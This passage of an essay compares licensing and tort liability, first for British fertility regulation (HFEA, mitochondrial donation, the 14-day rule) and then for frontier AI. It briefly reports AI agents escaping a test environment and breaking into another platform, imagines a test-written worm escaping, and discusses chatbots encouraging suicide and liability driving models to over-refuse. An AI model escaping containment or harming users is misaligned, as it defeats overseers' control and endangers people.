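Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a small amount of DNA, which a child inherits from the mother. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and whose nucleus has been removed. The child has nuclear DNA from the parents and a tiny amount of mitochondrial DNA from the donor.

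The 2008 revision prohibited genetic changes to embryos used in treatment, but it gave ministers the power to make an exception for mitochondrial disease. Ministers did not use that power for seven years, while expert panels reviewed the safety of mitochondrial donation several times and the HFEA consulted the public. In February 2015 the House of Commons voted to allow the technique by 382 to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and decides each patient's case separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that eight babies had been born, with faulty mitochondrial DNA either undetectable or at levels unlikely to cause disease.

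Research, consultation and cautious licensing took up most of the seventeen years between the 2008 revision and that report. Once ministers were ready, each House had to vote only once, and nobody could use the occasion to rewrite the rest of the Act.

### Why Parliament rarely reopens the Act

The 2008 revision took more than four years from the start of the government's review. It made joint legal parenthood easier for female couples and banned choosing a baby's sex for social reasons. It also wrote tissue typing into the statute, as Cherkassky notes in *Quintavalle*. In doing so, Parliament confirmed what the HFEA had already allowed. The revision also restricted embryo testing to a list of purposes, so the HFEA now has less freedom to approve a new purpose than it had in 2002.

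During the 2008 debates, members of Parliament forced votes on lowering the time limit for abortion. All the votes failed, but they showed ministers what might happen if the Act were reopened. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, acknowledged the same risk in the June 2026 House of Lords debate on fertility law. She still wanted reform but warned that legislators might "pile in with restrictions", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

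Governments can avoid some of this by attaching a small change to another bill. In 2022 a general health statute raised the usual limit on storing eggs, sperm and embryos from ten years to up to 55. Parliament can also act very quickly when it is alarmed, as it did over cloning.

### How definitions age

The 1990 Act defined an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", according to ICLR's *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). Six years later, scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep. They replaced the nucleus of an unfertilized egg with the nucleus of a body cell. This method uses no sperm, so fertilization never happens. The Act did ban replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but this kind of cloning starts with an egg.

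The ProLife Alliance, which opposed cloning, argued in the High Court that the Act did not cover cloned human embryos, and won in November 2001. The ruling meant that anyone in Britain could make a cloned embryo without a license, and even try to start a pregnancy with it. In less than three weeks Parliament made it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman.

The Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal in March 2003. The judges reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos outside the body and in 1990 knew of only one way to make them. They read the words about fertilization as a description of when an ordinary embryo came under the Act, and saw no reason to think Parliament would have left other embryos unregulated. The case shows that judges can sometimes stretch a statute to fit a new technology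 if its purpose is clear and its wording leaves some room for interpretation, although Lyria Bennett Moses's example of the horse-drawn carriage suggests that they cannot.

The 1990 Act could not be read to cover gamete intrafallopian transfer (GIFT) for couples who used their own eggs and sperm, because any fertilization happens inside the woman's body. Mohamed Taranissi pointed to this procedure when the HFEA refused to let him transfer extra embryos to Mrs. H.

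The gap mattered because transferring too many eggs could lead to triplets, just as transferring too many embryos could. Regulations based on a European directive brought GIFT under the licensing system in 2007. By then most clinics had replaced GIFT with IVF.

### What the Act now misses or forbids

Scientists can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos. These embryo models could help researchers study miscarriage or test whether medicines are safe in pregnancy, without using donated embryos. They fall outside the HFEA's licensing system. A voluntary code of practice has covered them since 2024, but the independent Nuffield Council on Bioethics doubts that the code will be enough in the long term.

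The council also thinks treating the models as embryos would be a mistake. Australia interpreted its law that way, which effectively halted the research there. The House of Lords' reasoning about cloning could have a similar effect in Britain if a judge accepted that an advanced model was a live human embryo. The council wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, to ban placing a model in a person or an animal for reproduction, and to let a regulator try lighter supervision.

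Eggs and sperm grown from other cells raise the opposite problem, because Parliament has already banned their use in treatment. The Act allows clinics to use only eggs from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes. In 2023 scientists reported the birth of mice with two biological fathers, and some researchers have predicted that usable laboratory-grown human eggs and sperm may be about seven years away. These could help people who produce none of their own, and let same-sex couples have children related to both partners. The ban does no harm while the technique is unsafe, but lifting it will require new legislation.

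Genetic scoring adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to estimate an embryo's chance of developing conditions such as diabetes or heart disease. American companies have sold these scores to IVF patients since about 2019, and some now offer predictions of height or intelligence. Medical geneticists' professional bodies have said the scores are not ready for clinical use, and the scores are not on the British list of permitted tests. In late 2025, however, newspapers reported that some couples in Britain had obtained their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to an American company. The Act can stop a clinic from running the test, but it has little power over a company abroad that receives the data.

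Online clinics have created a more ordinary gap. Apricity, which advertised itself as Britain's top virtual IVF clinic, gave advice and arranged appointments online, while licensed clinics carried out the procedures. A few days before Christmas 2024, it emailed patients to say it would close on January 1. One couple waiting for an embryo transfer did not know what would happen to their embryo. The HFEA could not help because it licenses premises and Apricity had none. According to Hansard's *Apricity Fertility Closure* (2025), the minister advised patients to check their consumer rights and contact trading standards officials if necessary. Patients could easily have assumed they were protected, since some virtual clinics list an "HFEA regulatory fee" among their prices.

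### What the HFEA has asked for

The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) contains 15 recommendations, including a power to fine clinics. At present the HFEA can suspend a license or add conditions to it only when it has, or suspects it has, grounds to revoke the license. This makes it hard to respond to a moderately serious problem, and a suspension also harms patients in the middle of treatment. Some respondents to the HFEA's consultation feared that rich clinics would treat fines as a cost of doing business or pass them on to patients. The HFEA replied that fines had worked in other industries and that it would also keep its stronger powers.

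The HFEA also wants to inspect risky clinics more often and reliable ones less often. The Act requires a visit to every clinic at least every two years, however good its record. The HFEA would like the law to cover online services. It would also like to shorten the appeals process, because one clinic's appeal can delay a change that the rest of the industry accepts. For new techniques, it suggests limited, closely monitored trials at a few clinics, followed by a decision on wider use.

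Not everyone thinks the HFEA deserves more power. Lord Winston, a pioneer of testing embryos for genetic disease, said in the June 2026 debate that it was no longer fit for purpose and that IVF should become a normal part of medicine. He said inspectors praised his laboratory one year and different inspectors condemned it the next, although nothing else had changed. A colleague then gave up embryo research. This is one scientist's account of one laboratory, but it suggests that an outdated regulator can also be too strict.

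### Fourteen days or thirty?

Scientists can now keep human embryos alive up to the 14-day limit, so their experiments end because of the law rather than the technology. In 2023 the HFEA asked for a quicker way to reconsider the limit but did not propose a new limit. A year later it recommended letting researchers apply, project by project, to continue for up to 28 days. According to BioNews (2024), the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said Parliament would also have to remove or change the law's reference to the primitive streak. Otherwise the experiment would still have to end when the streak appears, at around day 14.

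In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finished a longer review and recommended a maximum of 30 days. The extra time would let researchers study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers would have to justify a time limit for each project that went beyond 14 days, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the license. Parliament would still set a clear maximum for all projects.

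Supporters hope the research will explain some miscarriages and birth defects. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, is skeptical. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she points out that scientists once made similar promises about embryonic stem cells, and that the public hears about the benefits from the people who most want to do the research. She also suspects that the 14-day rule was never much of a moral constraint, because scientists began asking to extend it only when they could use the extra time.

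Smajdor is right to be wary of promises, and the roughly 110 participants in the council's citizens' summit could not test the scientific claims themselves. But uncertainty about benefits is normal in research, and it is not a reason to prefer a 14-day limit to a 30-day one.

The Bishop of Chelmsford's objection in the Lords is harder to answer. She opposes going past 14 days because she thinks an embryo's moral status depends on whether it has become an individual. A similar argument persuaded most of the Warnock Committee, and it does not support a 30-day limit. An embryo at 30 days also has the beginnings of a nervous system, though it is nowhere near able to feel pain. Supporters of an extension therefore need a new justification for the limit they propose.

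### Slow by design, and slow by accident

The government has not yet introduced a bill on any of this. Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Regulation)* (2025) records that the Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage proposed one in July 2025 to bring online providers under the HFEA. It did not become law. In the June 2026 debate Deech asked for a select committee and a draft bill. The minister, Baroness Blake, replied that the parliamentary session was too full to reform the Act, though the government was considering its options.

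On July 1 another minister said that possible reforms included powers over add-ons, the extra tests and treatments that clinics sell alongside IVF, often with little evidence that they work. She confirmed in Hansard's *IVF Treatment* (2026) that the Act gives no power to ban them. Two weeks later the health department and the HFEA published a new agreement on how they work together, but such an agreement cannot add to the HFEA's powers under the Act.

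The delay over the 14-day rule is partly deliberate. Parliament put the limits it cared most about in the statute so that neither scientists nor the HFEA could quietly relax them. A limit that the HFEA could waive would have done less to reassure the many members who had wanted to ban embryo research in 1985. The delay over fines and online clinics has no such justification. In 1990 the Act's drafters assumed that clinics were buildings, and correcting that takes the same scarce parliamentary time as changing the 14-day rule.

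The HFEA suggests a middle course for scientific limits, modeled on mitochondrial donation. Parliament would pass a law letting ministers propose a specific change, which would take effect only if both Houses approved it. This would be quicker than reopening the whole Act, and elected politicians would still have to vote for the change. But members can only accept or reject regulations, often after a short debate. The mitochondrial regulations followed years of public discussion, and a new limit on embryo research would need the same.

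### Faster and slower in America

Deech told the Lords that the United States is known as the "Wild West" of fertility treatment, and Baroness Boycott used the phrase in the same debate about her own family's experience of IVF. The description fits some techniques. Doctors treating a Colorado couple did not need a license to test embryos for a match with the couple's sick child. Adam Nash, the first baby known to have come from an embryo chosen this way, was born in August 2000, well over a year before the HFEA gave the Hashmis permission.

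Mitochondrial techniques also reached American patients first. In 1997 a New Jersey clinic reported the birth of a baby after doctors injected some of the contents of a donor's egg into the mother's. Other births followed, and tests found the donor's mitochondrial DNA in some of the children. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and some treatments that use human cells, told clinics that they needed its permission to continue, and they stopped.

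In December 2015, ten months after the British votes, Congress barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an embryo that has a heritable genetic change. Congress put the ban, which covers mitochondrial donation, in an annual spending bill and has kept renewing it. When the New York doctor John Zhang used a form of the technique for a Jordanian couple, he transferred the embryo in Mexico, and the baby was born in 2016. American patients have no regulator they can ask for permission, as British patients can ask the HFEA.

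Federal policy on research is similarly uneven. Congress has banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos since 1996, but no federal law limits how long a privately funded laboratory may grow an embryo. Some states prohibit embryo research and others fund it. An American scientist with private funding in a state that allows the research may therefore have more freedom than a British scientist, while an American colleague who depends on federal grants has much less.

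### Do courts adapt faster?

The evidence is mixed on whether courts adapt to new techniques faster than legislatures. One reason to expect courts to be faster is that they don't have to wait for a place in the legislative timetable. Britain's statute covering frozen embryos came two years before *Davis v. Davis*, which bound only Tennessee, but California's courts dealt with surrogacy much sooner than its legislature did.

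How well litigation keeps up with a new technique depends largely on how soon the technique produces a dispute. Divorces and contested births happen quickly, and the people involved know that they have a grievance. With genetic scoring, however, a child whose embryo scored as low-risk for heart disease may not fall ill for fifty years, if ever, and no one could then prove that another embryo would have done better. Complaints about advertising can come sooner, since patients need only show that a company misled them. Even so, American clinics had sold tests for abnormal numbers of chromosomes for well over a decade before patients brought a group of class actions in October 2024 over how companies had marketed the tests.

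Judges also have to apply the law as it stands. An American court can decide who owns an embryo or whether an advertisement was misleading, but it cannot review an application that Congress has forbidden the FDA to review.

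## When does a license control risk better than a lawsuit?

If a man chops down a tree and it lands on his neighbor's garage, the neighbor can sue, but a company needs permission before it runs a nuclear plant. In the early 1980s, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, tried to explain why society treats these risks differently and asked whether it should.

### Shavell's four tests

Lawsuits and regulation can both push people to spend the right amount on safety. In economic terms, people should keep spending as long as an extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability). Regulators encourage this by requiring precautions, and courts by making people pay for the damage they do. Shavell identified four things that determine which works better: knowledge of the risk, the injurer's ability to pay, the chance of escaping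 a lawsuit, and the cost of running each system.

A man cutting down a tree knows much more than any official about the chance that it will hit a nearby garage, so it makes sense to let him decide how careful to be and pay for his mistakes. The person creating a risk has less of this advantage in knowledge when everyone can see the danger, as with a truck carrying explosives through a tunnel, or when only specialists can assess it, as with many chemicals that cause cancer.

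The advantage also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a court needs to know what harm the defendant caused. Under negligence, it must also decide what reasonable care would have been, which requires much of the knowledge that a regulator needs. Bennett Moses doubts that courts are good at acquiring that knowledge. Cross-examination can expose a bad scientist, but it is a poor way to settle honest disagreements between good ones. A court also tends to focus on the design feature that injured the plaintiff, and changing that feature may make some other accident more likely.

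Liability deters less when the injurer cannot pay for the harm. A company with $10 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 billion accident than a $10 million one, because either would take everything it has.

Some people and firms that cause harm are never sued. A man with lung cancer may not know whether to blame his workplace, his medical X-rays or neither. Other harms take decades to appear, or are too small for each victim to justify hiring a lawyer. Courts can partly correct for this by raising damages. If only half of careless firms end up in court, doubling the damages restores the incentive to be careful, but only for firms that can afford the larger sum.

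Lawsuits have a built-in cost advantage over licensing because inspectors visit safe firms as well as dangerous ones, while courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Shavell (2012) later argued that this saving helps justify the closer look courts take at each defendant's conduct.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses the argument mathematically. A firm spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The socially optimal level of care minimizes the total expected cost, *x + p(x)h*. The firm has assets *y* and faces a probability *q* of being sued if it causes an accident, so it minimizes *x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)*. If a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full, the two expressions are identical and the firm takes the optimal level of care. If it might not be sued or could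 not pay in full, it takes too little care.

The regulator in the model has a different handicap, because it cannot tell how much harm each firm might do and so sets one standard to suit the average. Low-risk firms then spend too much on care and high-risk firms too little. The HFEA's limit on embryo transfers may have suited Mrs. H poorly for the same reason.

Liability can work better than regulation even when firms can't pay for all the harm they might cause and sometimes escape suit. In Shavell's numerical illustration, accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Liability alone beats regulation alone when firms have $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued, but regulation does better when those figures fall to $60,000 and 50%. Shavell also found that using both is often best, with a lower regulatory standard than regulation alone would need.

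### An invented example

To take an invented example, suppose an AI developer could spend $1 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society (0.1% of $5 trillion), so the developer should take it.

But the developer can pay at most $100 billion. Even if it is certain to be sued and to lose, the precaution saves it only 0.1% of that, or $100 million. A developer that cared only about money would not spend $1 billion to save $100 million.

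Liability alone would change the company's decision only if 0.1% of what it could pay were at least $1 billion, which means it would have to be able to pay $1 trillion. If it also had an even chance of escaping suit, it would have to be able to pay $2 trillion. Very few companies have a stock-market value that high, and a company whose model had just caused a disaster would probably not keep that value.

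Higher damages would make no difference, because the developer already stands to lose everything. It would also have little reason to buy full insurance, because without the precaution, a fair premium for $5 trillion of cover would be $10 billion, while the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million. Its managers might still take the precaution because they did not want to cause a disaster, but the public would then depend on their consciences.

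van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, make the same point about real developers: tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent harms that would cost more than the company has. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because it seems unfair or bad for society. The amount a developer expects to pay could therefore be lower still.

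A regulator could require the precaution, for a net gain of $4 billion. But suppose a second developer's model could do at most $500 billion of harm, and the regulator wrongly believes it is as dangerous as the first and requires the same precaution. For the second developer, the precaution is worth only 0.1% of $500 billion, or $500 million, but still costs $1 billion, so the requirement wastes $500 million.

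The rule is still worth having if it covers one developer of each kind. If it covers one dangerous model and nine weaker ones, it wastes $4.5 billion, which is more than the $4 billion gain. The rule's value therefore depends heavily on whether a compute threshold catches only the most powerful models or, as the EU's soon may, many ordinary ones as well. A regulator can also misjudge how much the precaution helps. If the precaution cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, it would not be worth requiring even for the dangerous model.

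Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts' mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, which discourages firms from entering a market or trying something new. Safety standards set in advance can encourage useful activity if firms that meet them face less liability or none. The Alabama fertility clinics that reopened once they had immunity fit this theory well, although the legislature did not require them to meet any safety standard in return.

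### Two fertility cases and an AI disaster

The table applies Shavell's tests to three cases. Each entry gives the answer and, in parentheses, the approach it favors.

| Test | Embryo-custody dispute | Clinic error | Catastrophic AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The couple (lawsuit) | The clinic, though a regulator can compare clinics (mixed) | The developer, though it may avoid looking (mixed) |
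| Can the injurer pay? | Rarely matters (lawsuit) | Usually (lawsuit) | No (license) |
| Might the injurer escape suit? | Hardly ever (lawsuit) | Often (license) | Quite possibly (license) |
| Which costs less to run? | Lawsuits (lawsuit) | Probably lawsuits (lawsuit) | Probably lawsuits, but the saving is trivial beside the harm (license) |

Shavell's theory is about accidents, so it fits a custody dispute only loosely, but its questions are easy to answer here. A divorcing couple know their own circumstances better than any regulator could. Their ability to pay damages rarely matters, because a judge can order the clinic to release the embryos or keep them. Neither person can hide from the other, since both know who is objecting and where the embryos are. Lawsuits like the Davises' are expensive for the couple but rare, and having officials review every couple's plans would cost much more.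 A fixed rule like the one Natallie Evans challenged may cost even less, but a court could apply it without a licensing authority.

It is harder to say whether licenses or lawsuits control clinic errors better. A clinic knows its own laboratory best, but a regulator can notice that many clinics are making the same mistake, as the HFEA did with missing consent forms. Most clinics can probably pay for a single error, particularly if they are insured, though a failed storage tank can destroy thousands of embryos at once. Lawsuits probably cost less to run, because the HFEA has to inspect good clinics too.

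The strongest reason to license clinics is that so many of their errors never lead to a successful lawsuit. Bennett Moses describes a New York patient, Cora Creed, who learned that her doctor had transferred her embryos to another woman. Creed sued for malpractice and lost because her distress did not result from a physical injury. In Virginia, a couple's embryos had to be discarded after exposure to a product that might have carried Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. A federal court rejected the couple's claims against the manufacturer for negligence, emotional distress and loss of life.

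Criminal law did little better in the 1990s, when the University of California at Irvine accused three fertility doctors of taking eggs from some patients and giving them to others. Prosecutors decided they could not charge anyone with stealing embryos, because they thought the theft laws required them to put a value on what was taken. Two of the doctors left the country. A court convicted the third, who was the least directly involved, of mail fraud over insurance claims.

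Sometimes no individual patient can prove a loss. If a careless clinic lowers every patient's chance of pregnancy from 30% to 20%, about one patient in ten misses out on a pregnancy because of it, but nobody can tell which patients those are. An inspector can detect the drop by comparing success rates, without identifying them.

For a catastrophic AI failure, the first test seems to favor liability, because a developer knows its own model best. But Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of a lawsuit can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing them. In Shavell's model, a regulator may also know about a danger that firms underestimate, in which case even firms that can pay damages in full will take too little care. A government with classified knowledge of biological weapons might know of such a danger.

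The developer's inability to pay is the strongest reason to prefer a license, as the invented example shows. The developer might also escape suit. Investigators would probably look hard for the cause of a major disaster, but they might struggle to decide whether to blame the company that built the model, another that modified it or a criminal who misused it. Lawsuits would still cost less than licensing, as they usually do. But there are few frontier developers to inspect, and even an expensive inspectorate would cost very little compared with a major disaster.

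The tests do not matter equally, so counting the entries in each column would be misleading. A developer's better knowledge of its model does not help much if the developer has no financial reason to act on it. The knowledge test still matters for how a regulator should work, because a regulator that cannot find out what developers know will write bad rules.

### When is it safe to wait?

Bennett Moses sees benefits in a "wait and see" approach to new technology, in which lawmakers first watch how courts, professional bodies and the market cope, then legislate where these do badly. She thinks this suited disputes over frozen embryos, because the legal uncertainty affected few people and clinics could keep the embryos while judges decided. The embryos' survival was less certain than it now seems, since the Davis case lasted longer than experts then expected frozen embryos to remain viable.

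Australia shows the benefit of waiting to legislate. Victoria's 1984 statute was so early that its drafters accidentally banned GIFT, the alternative to IVF that Britain's Act had failed to cover, and Parliament had to amend it in 1987. The statute also hindered genetic testing of embryos for six years. New South Wales waited, and its health department eventually concluded that professional rules had dealt well with many clinical questions. Its 2003 draft bill could therefore focus on what those rules had left out, including surrogacy and a register of donors.

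Bennett Moses acknowledges that waiting also has risks. Early choices can become hard to reverse once people have bought equipment and formed habits, and some harms cannot be undone. The first risk is serious in AI because, as Ramakrishnan notes, a few companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. A rule introduced after they have spent the money will meet much more resistance.

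Some AI disputes meet both of Bennett Moses's conditions. Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund the shop does not offer. The loss is small, the customer knows whom to blame, and a judge can remedy it by ordering the shop to pay. Two companies arguing over an AI system that did not work as advertised can also wait for a ruling. It would not matter much if the law on these questions stayed unclear for a few years.

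Other harms meet only one condition. Money can partly repair the damage when a hiring model wrongly rejects applicants, but the model may reject thousands of people before one learns enough to sue. When a chatbot contributes to a suicide, nothing can repair the harm to the victim, but the family can sue soon afterward and the case may protect others. Courts can be useful for these harms, but lawmakers have less reason to rely on them alone.

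The most dangerous failures meet neither condition. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), no court can get every copy back. van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that tests its model by asking it to write a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines. A judge could keep the Davises' embryos frozen during their case, but nobody could halt the worm while a court heard the case. For risks like these, someone must decide before the test whether the precautions are good enough.

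### Who gets heard?

A decision also depends on who takes part in it. Drawing on the legal scholar Neil Komesar, Bennett Moses warns that the parties in a case strongly influence courts, while legislatures and agencies hear mainly from organized interests. People generally take part when they have enough at stake to justify the effort. A large group whose members each have only a little to lose will usually stay quiet unless a few activists rouse it. Once roused, it can outvote everyone else, so politics can favor either a small, well-organized group or an angry majority.

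Technical subjects make the problem worse because officials have to rely on experts. Bennett Moses observes that scientific advice can look objective while reflecting its author's biases. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. A regulator that depends on those companies for information, and perhaps for its future staff, may come to share their view of what is reasonable, which is a form of regulatory capture that can happen without corruption.

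van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law may be harder to capture, because a company would have to influence many courts in many states instead of one agency. They concede that AI companies may be rich enough to try, and that industries have long lobbied legislatures to limit lawsuits.

Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, withdrew a license condition from every clinic in the country because its dispute with one license holder had become too expensive. The regulator was worn down more than captured, but the effect was similar. The same could happen with AI, since a frontier developer could afford a much longer fight than a fertility doctor could.

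The people an AI disaster would hurt are badly represented in both licensing and litigation. They usually cannot sue for damages before it happens, and few of them have enough at stake individually to lobby an agency. A legislature can at least reserve places for outsiders on the body that makes the rules. Australia's accreditation committee for IVF clinics had seven consumer representatives when Bennett Moses wrote, although she points out that nobody had elected them.

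## What can lawsuits do about frontier AI?

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* became the first major tort case about a chatbot built on a general-purpose model. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss it. By January 2026 Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it and four related cases, according to a news report that Ramakrishnan cites.

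Suits against OpenAI followed. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI replied in November that it had tested the model thoroughly and that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits on November 6. In December a bank acting for the estate of a woman killed by her son also sued. It alleged that before the killing ChatGPT had confirmed the son's delusion that she was plotting against him. Ramakrishnan lists the first suits of this kind, up to January 2026, and *Garcia* is the only one listed with a ruling.

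### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. A plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind.

Duty is usually easy to show after a death, because everyone must take reasonable care not to physically injure other people or damage their property. It is much harder to show when the harm is financial or emotional. Suppose a company's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot has sexual conversations with a child and leaves the child severely distressed. Ramakrishnan thinks current negligence law would give neither victim a claim, even if the developer had been careless.

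IVF patients met the same obstacle when clinics lost their embryos. A Rhode Island judge got around it by treating the embryos as irreplaceable property, but a distressed child has lost no property. Ramakrishnan wants judges to borrow from criminal law and the law on deliberate wrongs, so that developers would have a duty to take care not to release a model that does things that would be illegal if a person did them. Lawsuits would still not address some harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of election interference, which can damage a whole country without giving any one voter an injury to sue over.

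To prove breach, the plaintiff has to show that a careful developer would have acted differently. Judges look at what other companies do and treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness. The plaintiff also needs experts to explain the evidence. Independent ones may be hard to find, because some former employees of the developers probably still own shares, and outside testers depend on the developers for access to the models.

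Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule to make carelessness easier to prove. If a chatbot urged a user to kill himself, a jury could find the developer careless from that fact alone. Courts already reason this way about some accidents. When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, the pedestrian does not have to explain what went wrong inside. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

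Causation is probably the hardest step. The plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the model did. If the developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. An IVF patient who blamed her triplets on the number of embryos transferred would face a similar difficulty.

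When a defendant was clearly careless, judges sometimes relax the requirement to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. Nobody could tell whether a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipping company pay full damages. Courts also often presume that people would have heeded a warning that a company failed to give.

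A user's actions may come between the model and the injury. When a criminal misuses a model, many courts would excuse the developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is hard for developers to argue because they have warned about misuse themselves. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from suits over foreseeable shootings, because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ about AI as they have about guns.

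State courts also disagreed about frozen embryos, but disagreement over AI would have wider effects. An embryo dispute usually concerns one couple and one clinic. Because AI developers usually offer the same model across the country, a strict ruling in one state could change the model available in every state.

A developer's model may also reach the victim through another organization. Suppose a university carelessly adapts the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may be liable, but that the developer should not be unless the developer had reason to distrust the university.

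If anyone can download a model and run it privately, the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep records of its use. The requirement to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to make their models downloadable, which is riskier, although a jury might decide that the release itself was careless.

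### Is a chatbot a product?

Under product liability, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective rather than that the developer was careless. The plaintiff must show that the AI system is a product, that the defendant sold or distributed it commercially, and that a defect caused the injury. Only some of this law imposes strict liability. Under one test for defective design, courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits, which is close to deciding whether the maker was negligent. Under another, a design is defective if the product was less safe than consumers would expect, and a plaintiff can win without proving carelessness.

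The judge in *Garcia* decided that a chatbot is a product. Other courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as one in 2025. In lawsuits over social media and children's mental health, a federal judge in California treated some design features as products, while a state judge there decided that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. A plaintiff who fails to show that software is a product may therefore still have a case, so the label matters less than it did for embryos in Alabama.

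Product liability also has gaps. It does not cover harm from a model stolen from its developer, and it almost certainly does not cover harm from one that a developer gives away for no commercial reason. It does not cover models that a company uses only internally, either. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not sold or distributed the agents, so Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence to sue. Ramakrishnan therefore argues that product liability can add to negligence but cannot replace it.

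### Negligence or strict liability?

Legal scholars disagree about whether developers should pay only when they are careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability. Nobody can fully predict what a frontier model will do, so after an accident a court may be unable to name any precaution that would have prevented it. Weil thinks negligence law then does not protect the victim, because courts judge how carefully a company carried out an activity, not whether it should have started.

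Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful, so it would have to consider the whole risk before going ahead. The victim would not have to prove that a particular lapse caused the injury. Weil has also proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters. These damages would make developers bear some of the cost of harms too large for them to ever pay for.

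Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, with the reforms to duty and breach. He replies to Weil that courts can find a company careless for going ahead with a product at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI case in which the developer had argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. A jury might well punish a company for releasing a model that it could not make safe.

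His main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose people ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

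Weil responds that governments can subsidize useful AI directly. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not solve the problem, because the developer would get the money whether or not its model answered the question, and refusing would still be cheaper. A subsidy for each useful answer would work in theory, but it is hard to imagine any government running one.

Strict liability may also do less than negligence to prevent the largest disasters. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release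 might save the company by convincing a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

The two scholars are closer on chatbots than on other risks. Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for egregious malfunctions, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, because such malfunctions are already strong evidence of carelessness. Weil's rule would make the most difference when a developer took a reasonable risk that harmed someone else. Under negligence, that person receives no compensation, even if she never used the model. This is the best argument for strict liability, and it is strongest for a few extreme dangers, such as models that can design new pathogens.

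Even a narrow rule would need a clear boundary, though. The ability to find flaws in software helps people repair it as well as attack it. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could say when such an ability becomes abnormally dangerous without weighing risks and benefits, much as they do in negligence cases.

### Slow, costly and unpredictable

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, objects to relying on lawsuits under either rule. He argues that litigation is slow, costly and unpredictable, and he would give developers that meet approved private standards some protection from it.

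Ball is clearly right that litigation is slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. *Garcia* took about fifteen months just to reach a settlement, and developers released several generations of models in that time. The disagreement over whether software is a product also supports Ball's complaint that litigation is unpredictable.

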